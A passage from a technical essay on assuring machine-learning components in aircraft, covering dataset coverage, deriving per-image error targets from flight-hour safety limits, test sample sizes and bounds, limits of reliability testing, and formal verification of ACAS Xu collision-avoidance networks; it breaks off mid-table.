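EASA's MLEAP project looked for ways to measure completeness and representativeness. The consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, reviewed more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. It tried them on simple public datasets first, then took the suitable ones to aviation problems. The problem closest to the runway aid was finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. EASA's conference slides report these results, among others:

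| Method | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Plots images in a few dimensions to show gaps and clusters | Adding altered copies of the damage photographs made the points denser but less spread out |
| Graph-based search | Finds combinations of conditions with too few examples | Useful for a few categorical conditions; depends on the chosen threshold |
| Entropy | Compares the amount of information in images of different classes | A coarse first check |
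| Cleanlab, an open-source tool | Looks for wrong labels, odd images and near-duplicates | Flagged 143 near-duplicates among 3,659 training images of dents; people still have to examine them |
| Neuron coverage | Shows which neurons respond to the data | Altered copies made no visible difference, so the model had apparently learned nothing from them |

The consortium read the plots in the first row as showing a gain in completeness and a loss in representativeness. By its own definitions, though, a smaller spread seems more like a loss of completeness, which suggests that the method measures both only loosely. The graph-based search looks most useful for the runway aid, because the ODD table is already divided into bands and the search could list those with no images. It can search only the conditions recorded for each image.

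EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, identifies more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties. In *MLEAP*, the executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that none of the methods isolated even a few of these factors. All the methods needed expert interpretation, and none was sufficient alone. The summary recommends using both the ODD to specify data in advance and the trained model's behaviour to find what is still missing.

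Some gaps in the data can be found without a special method. The damage dataset had 522 test images of dents but only 3 of lightning strikes. With three images, the measured success rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so it cannot show whether the model meets the project's 95 per cent target for lightning.

### The LARD datasets and what synthetic images can do

LARD exists because real approach images are scarce and slow to label. The first version has 14,433 training images of 32 runways, all generated with Google Earth Studio. The test set adds 2,221 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. Ducoffe and colleagues aimed for a few hundred images per runway because thousands would have been too alike and a few dozen would have missed unusual positions.

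The second version has about 110,000 images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators, covering 260 airports. It adds airports with several runways, which handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. It still requires clear daylight and standard markings. The team began with the world's 300 busiest airports, dropped those with poor satellite imagery, then discarded individual images with damaged markings or impossible terrain. These exclusions are sensible, but they favour airports that are easy to render, and light aircraft often land at small fields that the dataset leaves out.

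Bougacha and colleagues used the new dataset to test how well a detector trained on one kind of image works on others. A network trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but badly on all others, a problem that testing only on X-Plane would not have revealed. The network trained on all five sources had the best average performance.

The researchers also compared a network trained only on runways inside the ODD with one trained on runways slightly outside it as well. The test set included 8,178 runways slightly outside the ODD, of which the first network detected 4,632 and the more broadly trained one 7,808. The broadly trained network scored worse inside the ODD (0.63 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect), but mainly because the scoring counted its extra detections as false alarms. When the researchers stopped penalising extra detections that were correct, the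 two networks scored about the same. Training slightly beyond the ODD therefore seems worthwhile, since an aircraft will sometimes leave it.

Those comparisons use only synthetic images. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real images. They trained the detectors on 1,000 real daytime images, on 10,000 synthetic images (half of them night scenes), or on both. The test set contained 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight airports that appeared in no training set.

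| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

(Average precision out of 100; higher is better.)

Synthetic images clearly helped. Chigot and colleagues report no night score for a network trained on synthetic day images alone, so some of the gain at night may come from having ten times as many images and many more airports, rather than from the generated darkness. The night score of 43 is still far below the daytime 67, so generated darkness was a poor substitute for real night images. The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much on 200 images.

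A realistic appearance is weak evidence that a synthetic image is adequate. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring, at each stage of the approach, whether a simulated coastal airport resembles real coastal airports more than real desert, mountain or urban ones. They don't offer this measure as a safety threshold, and they acknowledge that running the same system on real and simulated images gives more direct evidence. The first LARD dataset allows a small comparison of this kind because five runways appear in both the synthetic training images and the real test frames. If a network trained on those images fails on real frames of the same runways, the failure can't be caused by an unfamiliar runway.

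Zhu and colleagues point out another limitation of LARD, which is that it contains only single images, without the continuous sequences and motion data of a real approach. One bad image in a second may have little effect on the runway aid, but ten in a row may have a large one, and tests on single images cannot distinguish these cases.

### The condition nobody listed

The main objection to this approach is that a list of conditions contains only what its writers thought of. Cappi and colleagues concede that the list could be infinite, depending on its level of detail. In a preprint, Werner's team calls an operational domain complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing, which nobody can establish by reading the list. If a resurfaced runway were so dark when wet that it reflected the treeline, and the reflection looked like an edge, every value in the aid's ODD table could still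 be within range.

One way to find conditions that nobody listed is to collect data in flight. A camera on a real aircraft records wet tarmac whether or not anyone listed it. If the developer uses the same camera and mounting as the product, as the *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* recommends, it also records faults in the equipment. Flight is probably the best source of unexpected conditions, but collecting data this way is slow. Chigot and colleagues had real images from 27 airports and found that those from any one airport were repetitive, and that automatic labels could be wrong when cloud hid the runway. Zhu and colleagues add that crews cannot safely or repeatedly create rare visual failures in flight. Collecting data in flight therefore finds unlisted conditions that are fairly common, but not the rare ones.

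Another reply is to search for unexpected failures in the trained network. Cappi and colleagues suggest studying what it mistakes for a runway. If it picks out a motorway, the developer can add cars and central barriers to a list of features that should rule a runway out. Tools that show which parts of an image influenced the result can also reveal that a network relies on the colour of the grass, even when its answer is correct. These searches can find factors nobody had named, so they partly answer the objection. But they only cover images that somebody has collected or generated, so searching in a simulator that doesn't model reflections on wet tarmac won't find failures caused by those reflections.

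The remaining reply is to narrow the ODD. For the detector that Cappi and colleagues studied, this meant only one runway to choose from, nothing blocking the view, standard markings and clear daylight. With fewer conditions, the same number of images covers each more densely, and excluding rain would probably remove most wet runways and whatever is unusual about them. But a narrower ODD makes the detector less useful, and the limits can be chosen for convenience. The detector was restricted to daylight because of what Google Earth Studio could draw. Narrowing also doesn't remove unlisted factors that occur in good weather, such as fresh paint, and it helps only while the aircraft stays inside the limits. A pilot can tell that it is dark, but is unlikely to notice that the sun is 14 degrees from the camera's line of sight when the limit is 15, so something on board has to detect when a limit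 like this is broken.

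## Setting an error-rate target and testing against it

The safety assessment limits failures per flight hour, while developers measure the share of test images that a network gets wrong, so an applicant has to convert one into the other. Ordinary software needs no such conversion because it is assigned a DAL but no failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects authorities to require both a DAL and a failure probability for learned components.

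A failure probability may seem odd for a frozen model, which always gives the same answer to the same image. The chance lies in which image turns up. If Pr(x) is the probability of meeting image x in service, then

P(wrong) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every image x that the network gets wrong

The result depends on both the network and its operating conditions, so the same network can have a higher failure probability in winter, when the sun is low, than in summer.

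### From a failure condition to a miss rate

Pai's example, adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network searches camera images of the taxiway for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. When the software confirms a sign, the system alerts the crew. It can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

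Pilots should see the signs anyway, so the system is an extra layer of protection and a missing alert counts as minor. The limit is therefore 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to a missing alert, to divide this allowance among the possible causes. Missed signs get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

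The network can process 12 images in the time it has to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres a second, and the network must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to process the images.

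The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12, so the alert fails when the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss on each image, and the misses are independent, then

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires p to be at most 0.1, at which the alert would fail about once in 20,000 signs. A network that misses a tenth of its images can therefore meet the target, because the confirmation rule absorbs most of the misses. The calculation is sensitive to such details. Dmitriev and colleagues used a cruder formula and allowed p = 0.19 with five confirming images. By the formula above, that combination would fail about twice as often as the target permits.

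The derivation leaves out false alarms because Pai assumes that nothing near the taxiway resembles a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Requiring fewer confirming images is an easy way to reduce missed signs, but it also lets more false alarms through, so a real applicant would need a second calculation for false alarms.

The invented runway aid outputs a position, and every position is slightly wrong, so its error-rate target needs a definition of which errors count. An average error doesn't help much, since a small average can include a few very large errors. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set threshold. For the runway aid, the threshold might be the smallest error that could mislead a pilot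 about the approach path.

Suppose the aid updates its display once a second from the last ten images, and the display misleads the pilot only if at least six of the ten exceed the threshold. An approach from 3 kilometres to 300 metres takes 77 seconds and so has 77 updates. At one approach per flight hour, the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour becomes about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per update, and the same kind of formula gives a permitted error rate of about 3 per cent of images. These numbers are illustrative, but they show a method that DO-178C lacks.

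### Errors on successive images come together

The formulas above assume that errors are independent, meaning that an error on one image doesn't make an error on the next more likely. Suppose a network misses the runway in 1 per cent of images, and an approach has 100 of them. That rate alone doesn't show whether the misses are independent. If they are, the chance of missing the runway in every image is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If they always occur together, it is 1 per cent.

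Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the independence assumption fails, but argues that the formula only sets requirements, which the developer must verify with realistic, correlated data. This is reasonable if the developer verifies the requirement for whole encounters as well as the one for images. A network that misses one sign in ten in every image and finds the other nine in every image would meet the requirement of p = 0.1 exactly, yet its alert would fail for one sign in ten, 500 times the target. If no alert were missed, about 30 encounters with signs would rule out a network this bad with 95 per cent confidence, but showing that the alert meets its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 15,000.

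A shared cause is enough to produce such clustering. In the previous section's example, the runway aid is wrong on 0.1 per cent of images in ordinary light and 5 per cent in low sun. Low sun affects 2 per cent of approaches, so the aid is wrong on about 0.2 per cent of images overall. The table below applies the six-out-of-ten rule to that overall rate under different assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

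| How the errors are distributed | Chance of a misleading display per approach |
|---|---|
| Independent across all images | 10⁻¹² |
| Independent, but at a different rate in each kind of light | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Concentrated in approaches where every image is wrong | 2 × 10⁻³ |

Accounting for the sun raises the estimate by a factor of about four million, to nearly half the permitted 10⁻⁵. The estimate in the last row is 200 times the target. The per-image error rate is therefore almost useless as safety evidence until someone has measured how the errors cluster.

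Few measurements of the correlation between errors exist. Pai gives none, and the LARD datasets cannot be used to measure it because they contain single images. Paul and colleagues report tests that provide some indirect evidence. The network trained on all four lighting conditions had four to six times as much error at night as by day. Darkness lasts for the whole landing, so the large errors probably occur together. But these figures are average errors rather than rates of wrong answers, so the correlation cannot be calculated from them.

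A developer who has video can measure the dependence between errors. A simple way is to count how often the network gets an image wrong after getting the previous one wrong. If the network errs on 1 per cent of images overall but on 80 per cent of those that follow an error, the six-out-of-ten rule gives far less protection than the formula for independent errors suggests.

### How many images a test needs

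Clustering also reduces what a test can show. For independent images, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one:

P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here R̂ is the error rate on n test images, R is the true rate in the same conditions, and ε is the margin. Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives the size of the test:

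n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 images. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many, about 1.84 million.

For the braking system, Pai takes half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as the margin and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, which requires 26,393 images. That number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate and so overestimates the number needed when errors are uncommon. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number, and by that method about 6,800 images would be enough. In both cases the images must be independent, so in practice they must come from nearly as many different encounters with signs.

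Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data. If each approach provides m images, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images from the same approach, then n images are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the low-sun example ρ is only about 0.024, but at 770 images per approach that is enough to reduce each approach to the equivalent of about 40 independent images. The 18,400 images then have to come from roughly 460 approaches. If the errors within an approach always occurred together, the developer would need 18,400 approaches.

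The test set for the network that Paul and colleagues study happens to have 26,396 images, almost exactly the number Pai calculates. The simulator took one image a second as an aircraft moved along a single runway, so the set covers a little over seven hours of taxiing. That is a sensible size for comparing networks in a research project, but the images are very far from being 26,000 independent samples of the world's runways.

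### Bounds on generalisation

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network that the developer finished before looking at the test images. Developers have more training data than test data, so a similar guarantee from the training data would be useful. But training picks the network that does best on the training images, so its error rate on them is misleadingly low. A generalisation bound corrects for this by covering every network that training could have produced.

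A simple version counts them. If there are K possible networks, the margin by which the true error rate could exceed the training error rate grows to

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

The small taxiing network has 2,290 weights and biases. If the computer stores each as a 32-bit number, there are 2⁷³²⁸⁰ possible networks. With 179,327 training images and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.38. Even if the network made no mistakes on the training images, it could still be wrong on up to 38 per cent of new images under this bound. For a network with ten million weights, ε exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information about the error rate.

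Some finer bounds are based on how far training moved the weights, or how much the network could be compressed without harming it, instead of on a count of every combination of weight values. They can be much tighter, but for large image networks they rarely come close to the measured error rate, and none is likely to give a margin small enough to be useful for a target of 10⁻⁵.

EASA and Daedalean studied generalisation in a joint project that reported in 2020, and implementation and safety assessment in a second. The second project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), explains that a performance guarantee can be invalid even when the mathematics is right. For the guarantee to hold, the images in service must come from the distribution that the developer identified from the requirements. It must still hold after the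 model is moved from the training computer to the aircraft's processor. The developer must also control how often the test set is used.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how that last condition affects the number of test images needed. A developer who tests 100 finished networks on the same images and keeps the best one needs about 41,500 images, instead of the 18,400 needed for one network. The increase is modest, but it covers only networks fixed before testing, not ones retrained after the developer has examined the test failures.

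An applicant who must meet EASA's objective for a quantified bound will therefore probably rely on a separate test set. This can give a usefully tight bound on an error rate of a few per cent. A failure rate per flight hour requires a different calculation, which Dalla Corte leaves to future work.

### How many hours a test needs

The most direct evidence about failures per hour is to operate the whole system and count them. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

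T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The table shows what this means for each class of failure condition, and how long the testing would take with 100 aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year.

| Target per flight hour | Hours needed with no failure | Time with 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

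A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, so an aid with a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour would need about 474,000 hours instead of 300,000. The hours must also reflect how the aid is used in service. The runway aid does nothing in cruise, so at one approach per flight hour its developer needs 300,000 approaches, spread over the operating conditions in about the proportions expected.

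*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait more than a million years on average for one copy to fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

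Researchers have also examined whether a record of debugging could replace some of the testing. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, which may not continue that far, suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

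Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so fixing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the corrected program for a long time. This problem is probably worse for a learned component because retraining can change every weight, which makes the old version's record weak evidence about the new one.

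They did not conclude that the targets are absurd. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so this is a reasonable target for each. But an engineer can build a system that meets the target and have no way to show it by testing. Standards for other industries have the same problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, although it acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

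Readers have drawn opposite lessons from these papers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe engineers who reject probabilities for design faults altogether, and others who think the impossibility of testing justifies certifying software by its development process. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. Good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product, and there is little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. They also object to being credited with a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because they had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

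For the runway aid, that limit is probably around its own target. A manufacturer could conceivably collect 300,000 approaches in a few years, though this would be very expensive for a light-aircraft display. Collecting enough data is not feasible for the steering system that Paul and colleagues assume, which has a target of 10⁻⁹.

### Ways around the limit

An applicant can combine the test with other reasons for confidence. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the runway aid never shows a misleading position, and think that if it does, the rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. After 300,000 hours without a failure, Bayes' rule reduces their doubt from 10 per cent to about 0.55 per cent. The expected failure rate falls to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, whereas the test alone supports only 10⁻⁵ per hour.

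Nearly all the improvement comes from the initial 90 per cent, so that figure needs to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence of careful development is best understood as evidence that software may contain no relevant fault. Having no such fault is plausible for a short program that engineers have checked line by line, but much harder to believe of a network that its developers expect to be wrong on some images. The claim could still hold for the display if ordinary software reliably removed the network's wrong outputs, but the applicant would then have to defend that software's assumptions about how errors cluster.

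Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a safety argument contains a serious mistake, and the true failure rate in that case is 10⁻⁵, the overall expected rate cannot be lower than 10⁻⁷, however strong the rest of the argument is.

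How much redundancy helps depends on how often the redundant programs fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli give the example of three separately written programs that vote on the answer, each wrong on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two are wrong on about three inputs in a trillion, but if all three fail on the same inputs, the vote is no better than a single program.

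Testing will not easily reveal which case applies. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of continuous testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁵. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

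The steering system that Paul and colleagues describe has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own network. This should help if an insect hits one lens. It helps much less at night, because all three cameras are in the dark and networks trained on similar images are likely to make errors on the same ones. A second channel that works differently, such as a comparison with the satellite navigation position, is more likely to fail at different times from the cameras. The applicant would still need evidence that the two channels do not share a cause of failure, such as an error in the database of runway positions.

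The remaining way around the limit is to require less reliability from the component. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot establish a bound on the unsafe failure rate low enough for avionics, and questions whether software has to be that reliable. In the braking example it doesn't have to be, because the pilot is also looking for the sign. Testing against the target for a minor failure condition takes only 3,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a small test fleet can manage. Littlewood and Strigini likewise suggest setting less stringent requirements at the start of a system's operational life, so that people decide openly how much risk is acceptable.

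This is the most convincing of the replies, and EASA's exclusion of DAL A and B is consistent with it. However, it rules out using the component for the jobs where it would be most valuable. It also depends on the safety assessment being right about how the pilot will behave. If pilots came to rely on the alert and looked less carefully for signs, a missing alert would no longer be minor, and the 3,000 hours of testing would have been judged against too lenient an error-rate target.

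*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report the FAA issued in June 2026, covers work done from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates current verification and validation methods, run-time assurance (checking a system during operation), and contingency management (planning what happens when the system can't continue as intended). It concludes that safety-critical uses need significant advances in assurance and certification, and recommends AI-specific standards. How much evidence such standards should require is unsettled. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence an applicant should provide but deliberately leave open how much is enough at each level of criticality.

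### What simulation and stress tests add

As an exception to their conclusion, Butler and Finelli allowed that testers could in theory show ultra-high reliability for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a test lasting a tenth of a second, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission would take about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control software typically processes ten or more inputs a second. But if a whole approach counts as one input, the runway aid is closer to the exception than to typical flight control software.

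Simulation makes this practical. At 77 seconds each, 300,000 approaches take about 6,400 hours, which 100 computers running in real time would finish in under three days. Three billion approaches would take 10,000 computers about nine months. Littlewood and Strigini recognised in 2011 that cheap computing had made testing on this scale more practical. They pointed out that the remaining doubt is then about whether the test equipment is reliable, and whether the oracle, which decides if an answer is correct, is right.

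Simulation provides an exact oracle for the runway aid, because the positions of the runway corners are already in the simulator's data and nobody has to label the images. However, the simulated images may omit conditions that cause failures. Suppose the simulator cannot render the wet-tarmac reflection from the previous section, which occurs on one real approach in 10,000 and always produces a misleading display. The true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁴ per approach, ten times the target, and no number of simulated approaches will reveal it. Real flights can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only slowly. For example, 3,000 real approaches without a misleading display would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate, from all causes together, is below one in a thousand.

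Simulation is therefore better suited to covering known variations than to proving a total failure rate. It can also concentrate on difficult conditions. If low sun occurs on 2 per cent of approaches and were the only cause of misleading displays, the aid could fail on one low-sun approach in 2,000 and still meet 10⁻⁵ overall. About 6,000 low-sun approaches without a misleading display would show this, compared with 300,000 approaches in the usual mix of conditions. This saving depends entirely on low sun being the only cause. Ordinary light still needs to be tested, and since it makes up 98 per cent of approaches, testing it to the same standard would require most of the 300,000.

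Stress tests look for failures deliberately. Engineers add noise, blur the image, move the sun or let a search program adjust the scene until the network makes a mistake. This can reveal a failure in an afternoon that random testing would take years to find, and it gives the developer something to fix. The results don't measure the failure rate in service, because the test images are deliberately difficult. A network that fails on half of these images might fail on one in a million in service.

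Turning these failures into a rate requires an estimate of how often the difficult conditions occur. Pai proposes counting failures on abnormal inputs within the same allowance as ordinary errors, so that in the braking example both together would have to stay under 0.124. This is useful because a developer could otherwise report a good error rate on clean images and treat blurred ones as a separate matter. Pai leaves the method for future work, and it will need data on how often cameras in service deliver blurred or noisy images. If a search finds no failures, the developer knows that the network handles the images tested, but it could still fail on an image that lies between two of them.

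## Proving properties of a network instead of sampling them

A proof can cover every input in a region, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Proofs are possible because a frozen network is a fixed formula. They require a region that engineers can describe in numbers and a rule for which outputs are acceptable there. Collision avoidance provides both, so much of the early research concentrated on it.

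### A decision table too big for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems designed to replace TCAS, which large airliners carry today. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also tell the remote pilot to turn. ACAS X's designers divided possible encounters into a grid of states, set penalties for near-collisions and for disruptive alerts, and had a computer score every advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up the state closest to its measurements and issues the advisory with the best score.

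The turning table of ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table has 120 million states and 600 million scores. The designers had already reduced it from hundreds of gigabytes, but it still took up over 2 GB. They wanted a version under 120 MB that would run on existing avionics, because certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive.

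A network trained to reproduce the table's scores reduced the storage to 2.4 MB. A small error in a score can change which advisory ranks first, and with the usual squared-error training the network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the choice of advisory raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent. A later version uses 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of separation.

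Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of those 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states that need no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that need one. These tables have several times as many states as the one Julian and colleagues describe, so the networks may have been trained on a different version. Either way, an overall agreement rate can be high mainly because most encounters need no action.

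### How a solver proves a property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their solver with a network of two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is x without its sign. Suppose y must never exceed 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick way to check this is to pass ranges through the network. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so this method puts y between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the requirement. The range is too wide because the method ignores that the two neurons are never positive together.

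Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of x fixes this. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the requirement holds.

A network with 300 such neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by searching for a counterexample and repairing inconsistent values as it goes. Suppose it is looking for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5, which requires h₁ to be 0.5. That is inconsistent with x = 0, so it raises x to 0.5, which makes all the values consistent. When repairs keep failing, it splits a neuron into its two cases. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often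 left no need to split the rest.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 networks. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft directly ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
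| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The team judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real mismatch with the table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

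These properties are narrower than they sound. The first covers only aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. They would meet in under a second, so the proof rules out an absurd answer but does not show that the system prevents collisions.

Solvers have improved since 2017, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. The winning tool in 2026 also handles the types of network used for images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. They also explain that many solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while processors round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. An applicant would therefore need to prove the property with some margin, or prove it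 for the converted model that runs on the aircraft.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

Showing that a system prevents collisions requires following the aircraft through time. Reachability analysis does this by calculating every state the aircraft could reach.

Changing one sign in the two-neuron network turns it into a simple steering controller, u = h₁ − h₂. Let x be the aircraft's position in metres from the centreline, and suppose its position a second later is x − u/2. The aircraft starts somewhere between −1 and 1. If engineers treat this as one range, u also lies between −1 and 1, and the new position could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. This seems to allow the aircraft to drift outwards.

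Dividing the range into four half-metre cells gives a better answer. In the cell between 0.5 and 1, u is also between 0.5 and 1, so the aircraft ends up between 0 and 0.75. From the cell between 0 and 0.5, it ends up between −0.25 and 0.5. The results for the two cells on the other side mirror these. All these positions lie within the original four cells, so repeating the calculation adds no new ones. An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the centreline therefore always stays within 1 metre of it.

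Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied this method to two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. For HorizontalCAS, a solver took 227 hours of processor time to list every advisory the networks could issue anywhere in each of 74.1 million cells. The equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach a second later. The proof succeeds if the set of reachable cells stops changing without ever including a near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

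They proved both systems safe, but under restrictive assumptions. For VerticalCAS, the other aircraft had to fly level, and the pilot's acceleration had to be within 5 ft/s² of the expected value. When they allowed the pilot a three-second delay, the proof failed because the networks could keep reversing their advice. The proof succeeded again with a rule against a second reversal.

The first HorizontalCAS proof assumed that the other aircraft flew straight and the pilot turned at exactly the expected rate. With retrained networks that alerted more often, the proof allowed deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The decision table had allowed for other aircraft turning at up to 1 degree per second. With position errors of 5 per cent, Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety. A failed proof does not mean that a collision is possible, because the cells used in the proof overestimate where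 the aircraft can go. But a proof that assumes pilots respond perfectly is of limited use in approving the system.

### Safety Nets

If the table is the specification, engineers can also check the network against all of it. A Safety Net does this and keeps a record of every mistake:

1. Engineers train the network on the whole table. They hold no data back, because the network has to memorise the table rather than generalise from it.
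2. They run the network on every state in the table and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. They save each state where the two disagree, together with the correct advisory, in a small store.
4. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest state and looks in the store first. If the state is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

In August 2026, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) reported a study of this design using HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, titled *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tried different network sizes and types to find the smallest combination of network and store. The numbers of states and corrections below are calculated from their figures.

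| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
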